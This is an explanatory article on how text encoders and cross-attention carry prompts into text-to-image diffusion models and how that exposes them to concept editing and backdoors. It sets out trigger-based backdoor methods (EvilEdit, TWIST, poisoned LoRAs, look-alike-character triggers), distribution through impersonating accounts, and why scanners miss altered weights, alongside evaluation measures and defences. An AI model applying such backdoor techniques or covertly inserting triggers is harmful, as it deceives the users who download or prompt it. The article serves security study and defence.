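# Text encoders and cross-attention in text-to-image diffusion models, and their exposure to backdoors and concept editing

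## How a prompt becomes an image, and what an attacker can change

A text-to-image diffusion model is a group of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. Several developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what each network computes. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is a widely used family of such models. Anyone who has the weights can adapt the model to a new style or subject. They can also make it depict one thing as another, either whenever that thing is mentioned or only when the prompt contains a chosen word or phrase. Changing a few percent of the weights can be enough for this substitution, because the prompt influences the picture through only a small part of the model.

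### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion follows the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 is given the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat", a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. The text encoder then turns these numbers into the text embedding, a sequence of vectors with one per token. In this model the text encoder is one half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. A token's vector also depends on its context, so "cat" after "beautiful" gets a slightly different vector from "cat" alone.

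Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, whose encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that grid. They tried shrinking each side by factors from 1 to 32. At a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. Latent space is the space of all such grids. Working there saves a great deal of computation because most of the information in raw pixels is fine detail that viewers barely notice.

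Generation begins with a latent of pure noise, since there is no image to compress yet. The denoiser (a U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a transformer in many newer models) predicts the noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the text embedding. The program removes part of the predicted noise and feeds the result back into the denoiser, usually for some tens of steps. The early steps mostly settle the layout, and the later ones fill in detail. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

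The denoiser learns this from captioned images. Training adds known noise $\epsilon$ to an image's latent and adjusts the weights to make this error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the text embedding of the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction.

At generation time most systems add classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the pull of the prompt. The denoiser runs twice at each step, once with the text embedding $c$ and once with the embedding of an empty prompt, $\varnothing$. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

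$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

With $s = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction, and users of Stable Diffusion 1 often set $s$ to about 7.5. If someone has shifted what "cat" contributes to the prediction, guidance multiplies that shift as well.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt enters the U-Net only through the cross-attention layers, where each position of the latent draws information from the text embedding. A word's effect on the image therefore depends on the vectors that the text encoder outputs and on the key and value matrices that project those vectors inside the cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion instead trains the denoiser to work with an existing CLIP encoder, so people can swap and share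 the text encoder separately.

### Edits and backdoors

Concept editing changes a model's weights so that it depicts a chosen concept differently. A developer might want the prompt "a doctor" to produce women as often as men, or might use concept erasure, a form of editing, to stop the model from imitating a living artist. The developer makes the change openly and wants it to apply whenever a prompt mentions the concept.

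A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model produce an attacker's output when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be a character, a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a meaning. The target is the content, style or action that the attacker wants the model to depict. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, put the aim in a compact form. Let $f$ be the clean model, $f^*$ the altered one and $y$ the rest of the prompt. The attacker wants

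$$f^*(y \oplus \text{trigger}) \approx f(y \oplus \text{target})$$

and also wants $f^*(y) \approx f(y)$ for every clean prompt, meaning every prompt without the trigger. With "beautiful cat" as trigger and "zebra" as target, "a photo of a beautiful cat" should give the picture that the clean model would give for "a photo of a zebra".

Concept editing and backdooring can use the same arithmetic. EvilEdit takes a formula from earlier work on concept editing and applies it to the key and value matrices, which contain 19.2 million weights, or 2.2% of the U-Net. It adds a condition that "beautiful" and "cat" keep their usual projections when they occur separately. Without that condition, either word alone could set off the backdoor.

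The difference between a backdoor and an open edit can be even smaller. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) alters a single layer of the text encoder so that "dog" produces a cat. The trigger is an everyday word, so the change acts whenever someone asks for a dog, just as an open edit would. Only concealment makes it a backdoor, and it is impossible to tell from the weights whether the change was disclosed. Attackers can also change more than the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) places a backdoor in the source code that runs the text encoder.

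### How an altered model reaches a user

Most research on these attacks assumes an attacker who has a complete copy of the weights, changes them on their own machine, and uploads the result to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. The victim is a user who cannot afford to train a model from scratch and downloads the altered one. Assuming full access to the weights is reasonable for openly published models, which the attacker can download for free. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer and, in EvilEdit and TWIST, no training data.

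Persuading people to use the altered copy is harder. Wang and colleagues suggest a look-alike account name, "runwaym1", which replaces the final letter of "runwayml", the account associated with Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the digit 1. They warn that users may see violent or erotic pictures they did not ask for, or may feed the model's pictures into another system. If a model draws speed limit signs for "stop sign" and someone uses its output, unchecked, to train a traffic sign recogniser, the error enters the recogniser's training data. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, imagine a company that adapts a poisoned model to its own product, publishes it, and is blamed when it produces racially offensive pictures.

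The attacker may also publish only a part. TWIST assumes a shared text encoder. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, assume a LoRA, and this matters because LoRAs are what many hobbyists actually exchange. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product the program adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and together they hold 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. The resulting file is small, and a user can load it on top of a model already on their disk. Lyu and colleagues built a LoRA that draws cars normally but draws a cat for "cool car". On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their method produced the target in 99.8% of images from triggered prompts. An ordinary LoRA trained on the same kind of poisoned data did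 so in only 5.4%, so mislabelled pictures alone were not enough to create a reliable backdoor of this sort.

### What people share, and what has turned up

People reuse one another's models on a large scale. Li and colleagues report 114,700, 64,000 and 18,200 downloads for the three most popular text encoders on Civitai. Lyu and colleagues write that a single popular LoRA can reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads, but they cite no source.

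A much larger count comes from Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. They searched eight model-sharing sites for text-to-image models whose descriptions advertise uses that the sites prohibit or restrict, chiefly sexual content and copyrighted characters. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies on different sites separately, and 22,806 of these were LoRAs. The most popular had 19 million downloads. This is a survey of one disreputable corner, and it did not look for hidden backdoors, so its percentages should not be read as describing all shared models. Some of what it documents would still help someone who wanted to spread a backdoor:

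- Copies travel. The sites themselves had copied 40.76% of the entries from elsewhere, and 11.99% remained available through an aggregator called CivArchive after the original site had banned them. Taking down one bad upload would often leave others standing.
- Records get lost on the way. Of the 942 Hugging Face repositories that hold files for CivArchive, about 80% had no description of the model or an empty one.
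- Users are accustomed to typing trigger words. For 77.19% of the models the creator openly states a word or phrase that calls up the trained style or character, and many of these have little to do with the model's subject. An attacker could presumably list a word with a second, undisclosed effect and few people would find it odd.

Old models also stay in circulation. More than a fifth of the entries that name their base model build on Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, so an attack that works only on those versions could still affect users.

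No public report appears to describe a text-to-image checkpoint (a saved set of weights) found in circulation with a learned backdoor. Researchers built the known examples. Li and colleagues mention a Hugging Face model, downloaded more than 33,000 times in a month, that other researchers considered likely to contain a backdoor, but its name identifies it as a classifier of toxic comments, not an image generator.

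Investigators have found malicious code. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones. They were language models with malware hidden in the file or instructions planted in the template that formats each prompt. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes files that had the usual names of LoRA weights and ran hostile commands when a program loaded them. The kind of impersonation that Wang and colleagues propose also happens. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a copy of an OpenAI repository under a similar name reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list. The copy showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that figure. The harm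 came from a script that stole data, so the attackers did not need to alter any weights.

These cases make the delivery route credible, but they are little evidence of how common learned backdoors are. A malware scanner looks for malicious code, so it would not flag a backdoored value matrix, which is a table of numbers like any other. Lyu and colleagues state that the main sharing sites generally do not audit LoRAs for backdoors. If that is right, a backdoored image model could circulate for a long time before anyone reported it, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none exist.

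### Measuring a backdoor

An evaluation has to establish that the trigger works and that the model otherwise behaves as before. The EvilEdit experiment with "beautiful cat" and "zebra" uses the usual measures. The table compares the clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version altered by EvilEdit and one altered by BadT2I, an earlier attack that trains the U-Net on poisoned data.

| Model | Attack success rate | CLIP score against target | CLIP score, clean prompts | FID, clean prompts |
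|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0% | 9.98 | 26.33 | 16.16 |
| BadT2I | 47.5% | 21.01 | 26.30 | 16.52 |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 31.11 | 26.31 | 16.29 |

Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts whose images show the target, according to a chosen judge. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 images with each model from the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat" and used an image classifier to count how many showed a zebra. The count was 0 for the clean model, 475 for BadT2I and 1,000 for EvilEdit.

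The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, here multiplied by 100. On triggered prompts, a high score against the target means that the attack works. The formula in EvilEdit compares the image with the triggered prompt itself, but the reported numbers make sense only as a comparison with the target. The clean model draws cats when asked for cats, so its images should score well above the reported 9.98 against the prompt. On clean prompts the score should stay the same, and it drops by only 0.02.

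FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception reduces each image to a vector of features. The measure then takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each set and computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

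with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 captions from the MS-COCO image collection and saw a rise of 0.13. A small rise is reassuring only up to a point: FID describes the whole set of images at once, so a change that affects a handful of prompts hardly moves it.

FID and CLIP scores are mainly useful for comparisons within one study. For the same clean Stable Diffusion 1.5, also with 10,000 MS-COCO captions, Li and colleagues report an FID of 23.80 and a clean CLIP score of 14.49. Success rates also depend on the prompts, the targets and the judge. In Li and colleagues' own tests, EvilEdit's success rate averaged 12.75% over five targets.

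## Text encoders from Stable Diffusion 1 to current models

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 123 million weights. Black Forest Labs (2025) pairs its image model FLUX.2 with an encoder that has 24 billion, roughly 200 times as many. The newer encoders were also trained on different data, and some image models use two, three or four encoders together. These choices affect how much an attacker gains by altering one encoder file.

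### How a CLIP text encoder works

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP. Its tokeniser converts the prompt to lower case, then applies byte pair encoding, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into shorter pieces. The vocabulary has 49,152 entries. Lower-casing makes "Cat" and "cat" the same token, but a Latin "o" and a Cyrillic "о" become different tokens because they have different character codes, even though they look the same. An attacker can therefore use a look-alike letter as a trigger that a reader of the prompt will not notice.

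The tokeniser also adds a start marker and an end marker. The CLIP paper gives the maximum length as 76 tokens, but the encoders in Stable Diffusion have 77 positions, which leaves 75 for the prompt. Programs fill unused positions with padding, and they either cut off prompts that are too long or encode them in several pieces.

The encoder is a transformer, a stack of layers that each update every token's vector with information from other tokens' vectors. The version in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer has about $12 \times 768^2$ weights, or 7.1 million, so the 12 layers have about 85 million. The table of starting vectors for the vocabulary adds $49{,}152 \times 768$, or 37.7 million, which brings the total to about 123 million.

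CLIP uses causal attention, so a token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Radford and colleagues kept this restriction to preserve the option of starting from a pre-trained language model, which they left for future work. In "a bat hanging in a cave", the vector for "bat" cannot reflect the cave, which comes later. The start marker's vector is the same for every prompt. The end marker and the padding come last, so their vectors can carry information about the whole prompt. A trigger word at the beginning of a prompt can therefore shift nearly all the vectors, whereas one at the end can shift only its own and those of the end marker and the padding.

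A CLIP text encoder can produce a pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole prompt, as well as the text embedding. To compute the pooled embedding, the encoder normalises the last layer's vector at the end marker and multiplies it by a learned matrix. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes both outputs. Stable Diffusion 1 uses only the text embedding.

### What the contrastive training teaches

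CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying texts, which OpenAI collected from the internet. To cover many subjects, Radford and colleagues searched for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. In one training step, the text encoder turns each text in a batch of $N$ pairs into a pooled embedding, and a separate image encoder turns each picture into a vector of the same length. Training then raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of all the mismatched ones. If $t_i$ and $v_i$ are the text and image vectors of pair $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is a learned scale factor, the loss is

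$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha\, t_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha\, t_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{\alpha\, t_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha\, t_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The first term is small when a text is closer to its own image than to the other images in the batch, and the second makes the same comparison from an image to the texts. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step compares more than a billion text-image combinations.

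CLIP's training gives its text encoder vectors that already carry some information about appearance, which is presumably much of why it was attractive for image generation. But the training loss uses only the pooled embedding, which comes from the end marker's vector. The last-layer vectors of the ordinary tokens don't affect that embedding, so training doesn't directly shape them, even though Stable Diffusion 1 uses them. The ordinary tokens' vectors in the second-to-last layer do affect it, because the end marker's final vector is computed partly from them. That may be one reason later models use the second-to-last layer.

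Matching is also an easier task than reproducing a caption. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the captions' exact words, but a transformer trained that way learned to recognise image classes three times more slowly than a simple model that predicted only which words occurred. Replacing prediction with matching made the simple model learn another four times faster. But the nouns alone are often enough to match a caption to its picture, so this training does little to make the encoder represent which adjective belongs to which noun, or what is to the left of what.

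Results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks generated pictures for the requested objects, colours and positions, fit this explanation. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 0.04 out of 1 on positions and 0.06 on giving each object its own colour. The paper's largest model scores 0.33 and 0.60. The encoders can explain only part of the gap, though. In a separate test in the same paper, replacing half of the training captions with more detailed synthetic ones raised a smaller model's success at assigning colours from 11.75% to 24.75%.

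### Encoders that learned from text

T5, which Google researchers published in 2019, learned from text alone by filling in removed passages. It has an encoder and a decoder, but image models use only the encoder. The encoder's attention is not causal, so the vector for "bat" can reflect a cave mentioned later in the sentence. Because T5's training included no images, its vector for "zebra" reflects how people write about zebras, and the denoiser has to learn what zebras look like from captioned images.

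Large language models such as Llama are trained to predict the next token of a text, and their attention is causal, like CLIP's. To use one as an encoder, an image model runs the prompt through it once and takes the vectors from one or more layers, without generating any text. The last layer's vectors serve to predict the next token, so that layer is not an obvious choice. According to *HiDream-I1* (2025), a report by the developer HiDream.ai, fine detail tends to get diluted in the last layer, so HiDream-I1 takes vectors from several intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

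A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts: a language model that starts from the weights of the text-only Qwen2.5, a vision encoder that cuts a picture into patches and computes features for them, and a small network that compresses those features before they enter the language model. Qwen-Image uses the 7-billion-parameter version as its only text encoder. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) argues that a vision-language model suits image generation better than a text-only one because its language and image representations are already aligned. Using a vision-language model also lets a user supply a picture along with an instruction. In Qwen-Image-Edit, the model processes the source picture and the instruction together, and its final layer's vectors go to the denoiser (*Analysis-by-Proxy*, 2026).

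### The generations compared

In the table, "sequence" means the text embedding and "pooled" means the pooled embedding. Where a developer's report omits a size, width or layer, the entry comes from the model's published configuration or code. For encoders that supply both outputs, the table gives the layer used for the sequence.

| Image model | Text encoder | Parameters | Vector width | Layer read out | Output used |
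|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 123M | 768 | last | sequence |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | OpenCLIP ViT-H | about 350M | 1,024 | second to last | sequence |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L | 123M | 768 | second to last | sequence |
| | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 694M | 1,280 | second to last | both |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 123M | 768 | second to last | both |
| | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 694M | 1,280 | second to last | both |
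| | T5-XXL | 4.7B | 4,096 | last | sequence |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 123M | 768 | last | pooled |
| | T5-XXL | 4.7B | 4,096 | last | sequence |
| HiDream-I1 | CLIP-L/14, long-context | about 123M | 768 | last | pooled |
| | CLIP-G/14, long-context | about 694M | 1,280 | last | pooled |
| | T5-XXL | 4.7B | 4,096 | last | sequence |
| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8B | 4,096 | several intermediate | sequence |
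| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7B | 3,584 | last | sequence |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Mistral Small 3 | 24B | 3 × 5,120 | 10, 20 and 30 of 40 | sequence |
| Z-Image | Qwen3-4B | 4B | 2,560 | second to last | sequence |

The names beginning with "ViT" technically refer to the image encoder paired with each text encoder, but people use them for the pair.

Stable Diffusion 2 replaced OpenAI's encoder with one from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists the new encoder as OpenCLIP ViT-H, whose vectors are too wide for a Stable Diffusion 1 denoiser. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes CLIP-L as the typical encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.0 as well as 1.5. The OpenCLIP models in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) were trained on up to two billion image-text pairs from the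 public LAION collection. They improve with size differently from OpenAI's models despite identical architectures, probably because of the training data.

SDXL went back to OpenAI's encoder and added a much larger one from OpenCLIP. The two encoders use the same tokens, so SDXL concatenates their vectors for each token into a single vector of $768 + 1{,}280 = 2{,}048$ numbers. The denoiser also receives the larger encoder's pooled embedding, which Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 did not use.

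The next models added T5. FLUX.1 takes the sequence of token embeddings from T5 and uses CLIP only for the pooled embedding. HiDream-I1 does much the same with two CLIP encoders adapted to longer prompts, although its report describes their outputs only as "presumably pooled". The model projects the vectors from T5 and from the chosen Llama layers to a common width and concatenates them into a longer sequence.

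From August 2025, the main open models returned to a single encoder, now a very large one. Xu, Gu and colleagues explain in *Welcome FLUX.2* that FLUX.2 stacks the outputs of intermediate layers of one Mistral model. According to *Z-Image* (2025), the Z-Image model uses the comparatively small Qwen3-4B, partly because it handles both English and Chinese. Z-Image's denoiser has 6.15 billion parameters, so the encoder is about two thirds the size of the denoiser, compared with about one seventh in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

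*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) presents a single transformer with a shared scheme for turning text and images into tokens, in versions of 8 billion and more than 200 billion parameters. This design may leave no separate text encoder for an attacker to replace, in which case the attacker would have to alter the image generator itself.

### How Stable Diffusion 3 joins three outputs

Esser and colleagues build two inputs for the denoiser, a single vector and a sequence. The steps are simple enough to follow number by number:

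1. Each CLIP encoder supplies a pooled embedding, one of 768 numbers and one of 1,280. Laid end to end, they form a single vector of 2,048.
2. Each CLIP encoder also supplies 77 token vectors from its second-to-last layer. The program joins the two vectors for each token, as in SDXL, which gives a grid of 77 rows and 2,048 columns.
3. T5 supplies its own 77 token vectors from its last layer, each with 4,096 numbers.
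4. The CLIP rows are too short to stand in the same grid as the T5 rows, so the program fills each of them with 2,048 zeros.
5. It places the T5 rows below the CLIP rows. The result has 154 rows and 4,096 columns.

Writing $C_L$ and $C_G$ for the two CLIP sequences and $T$ for the T5 sequence, the text embedding is

$$c = \begin{bmatrix} \,[\,C_L \;\; C_G \;\; 0\,]\, \\ T \end{bmatrix} \in \mathbb{R}^{154 \times 4096}$$

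These steps keep the encoders' outputs separate, so altering only the smaller CLIP encoder changes only the first 768 columns of the upper half and the first 768 numbers of the pooled vector. The outputs mix inside the denoiser, where text and image tokens share joint attention. The upper and lower halves also divide the prompt differently because T5 has its own tokeniser, so row 5 of one half need not correspond to row 5 of the other.

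The model uses the pooled vector separately from the sequence, together with the step number, to adjust the denoiser's layers as a whole. Esser and colleagues point out that the pooled vector retains only coarse information about the prompt, so the model also needs the sequence.

During training, the program replaced each encoder's output with zeros in 46.4% of steps (the main text of the paper has 46.3%), independently of the other two. All three outputs were therefore zero in $0.464^3$, or about 10%, of steps. These steps served the original purpose of supporting classifier-free guidance, which needs a denoiser that can also make a prediction without a prompt. All three encoders were present in only $0.536^3$, or about 15%, of steps. In the remaining three quarters, the denoiser trained with one or two encoders, so a user can also leave out any encoder when generating images.

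Of the three text encoders, T5 is the obvious one to leave out because its 4.7 billion parameters take up a lot of graphics memory. When Esser and colleagues had people compare images made with and without T5, the version without it won 50% of the comparisons on visual appeal, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on rendering written text. They found T5 important mainly for very detailed prompts and longer written text. So for an ordinary short prompt, the two CLIP encoders, which together are about a sixth of T5's size, provide most of the necessary information.

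### What this means for tampering

Developers usually freeze the text encoder while the denoiser trains, as with Stable Diffusion 1. Esser and colleagues computed the embeddings for their whole data set once, before training, and Z-Image also uses a frozen encoder. The encoder affects such a denoiser only through its output vectors, so any network whose vectors have the right width and similar values can run in its place. The program will not report an error if someone has altered the encoder. Chen and colleagues therefore treat encoders as plug-and-play modules and assume an attacker who can change one or more of them but has no access to the denoiser.

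Stable Diffusion 1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 all use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L, so a single altered file could in principle reach users of all four. Its effect would depend on which of the encoder's outputs each model uses. If an attacker changed only the last layer, the change would affect every vector that enters the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1. It would have no effect in SDXL, which uses the output of the layer before it and takes its pooled embedding from its other text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the change would act only through the pooled embedding.

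Using several encoders makes an attack harder too, because the unaltered ones still encode the original prompt. The number of encoders an attacker must alter depends on the target. A defender who suspects one of Stable Diffusion 3's encoders can switch it off and see whether the odd images stop, though this lowers image quality somewhat.

FLUX.2's text encoder is too large for most home computers, but altering it does not take a large company's resources. *FLUX.2 Dev Text Encoder*, published on Hugging Face by the user msrcam, is a version fine-tuned on 13,956 captions with one data-centre graphics card. The LoRA alone is 529 MB, and the merged file, advertised as a "drop-in replacement", is 35.6 GB. The merged file keeps only 30 of the Mistral model's 40 layers, which is sufficient because FLUX.2 uses no output from the layers above the thirtieth. There is no sign that this encoder is malicious,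 but replacement encoders for a current model already circulate from private accounts, and Hugging Face does not track how often people download this one.

Freezing the encoder helps defence because a clean copy should match the original release exactly, and anyone can compare the two files. But people often download compressed copies. TensorTemplar's *FLUX.2 Text Encoder (FP8)*, for example, needs about 24 GB of graphics memory instead of 48. It combines a tokeniser from Mistral with weights that Red Hat compressed. Compression rounds almost every weight, so the file no longer matches Mistral's, and a user would have to repeat the conversion to check it. It is also unclear which Mistral release is the original, because Xu and colleagues name Mistral Small 3.1 as the encoder, whereas Black Forest Labs names version 3.2 in its instructions.

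Some users don't run the text encoder on their own computer. The model page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* shows how to run the denoiser on a home graphics card while a remote server encodes the prompt. Whoever controls the server could alter the encoder for all users or only some, and users could not inspect the encoder's weights.

Many recent systems also use a language model to rewrite the prompt, which adds a complication when the text encoder is itself a language model. Black Forest Labs recommends rewriting prompts for FLUX.2 and offers the option of doing so with the same Mistral model that encodes the text. Chen and colleagues warn that rewriting tools can insert a trigger into a prompt without the user noticing. If one altered model does both jobs, it could insert the trigger when rewriting the prompt and respond to it when encoding the text. It could also write the target directly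 into the new prompt, without using a trigger. Anyone who read the rewritten prompt would see that substitution, but comparing the images with only the user's original wording would not show whether the rewriting or the encoding had caused it.

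## How text reaches the image: cross-attention and joint attention

In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, the text encoder's vectors enter the denoiser only through cross-attention layers. SDXL adds a second, smaller route. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX instead use joint attention, which changes the text vectors as they pass through the denoiser. This matters for tampering because the fastest known edits, which take about a second, rely on the text vectors staying the same.

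### Queries, keys and values

At every step the U-Net represents the unfinished picture as a grid of positions, each with its own vector of features. Let $\phi_i$ be the features at position $i$ and $c_j$ the text embedding's vector for token $j$. A cross-attention layer first multiplies them by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_q\,\phi_i, \qquad k_j = W_k\,c_j, \qquad v_j = W_v\,c_j$$

The vector $q_i$ is the query of the image position, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and the value of the token. The layer compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

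$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Papers usually stack the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices and write the whole calculation as

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The softmax, the step with the exponentials, makes all the weights positive and makes the weights at each image position add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ compensates for the length of the vectors. Without it, long vectors would tend to give large products, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on a single token.

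A further learned matrix transforms the output $o_i$, and the layer adds the result to the features at position $i$. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in heads that each have their own keys, queries and values. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has eight heads per layer.

The prompt appears only in the keys and values. The text embedding is the same at every layer and step, so a program can compute all the keys and values for a prompt once and reuse them throughout generation, while the queries change as the picture forms.

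### An example with three tokens

This example uses the prompt "a beautiful cat", without the start marker, end marker and padding, and one image position where the cat's back will be. The numbers are invented. Keys have four entries, so $\sqrt{d} = 2$, and values have two to keep the arithmetic short. We assume that a large first entry in the output leads to cat fur and a large second entry leads to zebra stripes. The query is $q = (2, 1, 0, 1)$.

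| Token | Key | $q \cdot k$ | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| beautiful | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, 1) |
| cat | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each one by this sum gives the weights. The output is

$$0.090\,(1,1) + 0.245\,(1,1) + 0.665\,(10,0) \approx (6.99,\; 0.33)$$

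so this position gets fur.

Now suppose someone changes $W_v$ so that the value of "cat" becomes $(0, 10)$, which we can treat as the value of "zebra". The keys haven't changed, so the attention weights stay the same, and the output becomes $(0.33, 6.99)$. The position still gets most of its information from "cat", but that information now describes a zebra.

Changing a key also affects the weights of the other tokens. If an edit to $W_k$ turns the key of "cat" into $(0, 0, 2, 0)$, its product with the query drops from 4 to 0. The weights become 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, and the output is $(2.91, 0.79)$. The weight of "beautiful" more than doubles, although its own key is unchanged, because the weights must add up to 1. For the same reason, a token whose key matches the queries at every image position can take most of the weight from the rest of the prompt.

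### What attention maps show

The weights $a_{ij}$ for one token, laid out over all image positions, form that token's attention map. In the example, the map for "cat" would have 0.665 at the chosen position and presumably less in the background. Stable Diffusion 1.5 computes a map for each of 77 token positions in each of eight heads in each of 16 layers. That makes 9,856 maps every time the denoiser runs, so researchers usually average them. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) average each token's map over 50 steps and look for signs of a backdoor in the result.

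The best-known study of these maps is *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* by Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), who wanted to edit a generated picture by changing its prompt. Rerunning the model with the new prompt does not work well, even from the same initial noise. When they changed "lemon cake" to another kind of cake this way, the picture's structure changed completely.

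In their averaged maps, the positions that make up a bear attend most to the word "bear", and those that make up a bird to "bird". The outlines are already visible in the maps from early steps, which suggested reusing the maps to keep the layout. Their method generates both pictures at the same time from the same noise. At each step, it replaces the attention maps in the new prompt's run with those from the old prompt's run, while the values still come from the new prompt. The new cake then appears in the position and shape of the old one.

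Hertz and colleagues vary this in a few ways:

- To replace a word, as in "a big red bicycle" and "a big red car", the method copies all the maps but can stop after some of the steps.
- To add words, as in "children drawing of a castle next to a river", it copies maps only for the words that both prompts share. The new words keep their own maps.
- To make a ball more or less fluffy, it multiplies the map for "fluffy" by a number between −2 and 2 and leaves the other maps alone. The weights then no longer add up to 1.

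They can also copy the map of a single word. Doing so for "butterfly" kept the butterfly and let them replace everything around it.

Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, turned these observations into a rule of thumb that keys control where a thing appears and values control what appears there. The survey *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes maps and values in much the same way. Tewel and colleagues used the rule to teach a model a particular object, such as a teddy bear named Hugsy, from a few photographs. With an earlier method that learns a new word for the object, the new word's attention map tended to spread over the whole picture, and the model ignored the rest of the prompt. They therefore fixed Hugsy's keys to those of the general word "teddy" and learned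 only new values. The resulting file takes about 100 KB per object.

The rule is useful, but its wording suggests a cleaner division than the evidence supports. Hertz and colleagues copied whole maps, and a map depends on the queries as well as the keys. They also worked with Google's Imagen, not Stable Diffusion, and most of their evidence is example pictures. The rule failed in one of those examples. When they copied the bicycle's maps at every step while asking for a car, the model drew a bicycle. A map fixes an object's outline as well as its location, and once enough of the outline was set, the values for "car" could not produce a car.

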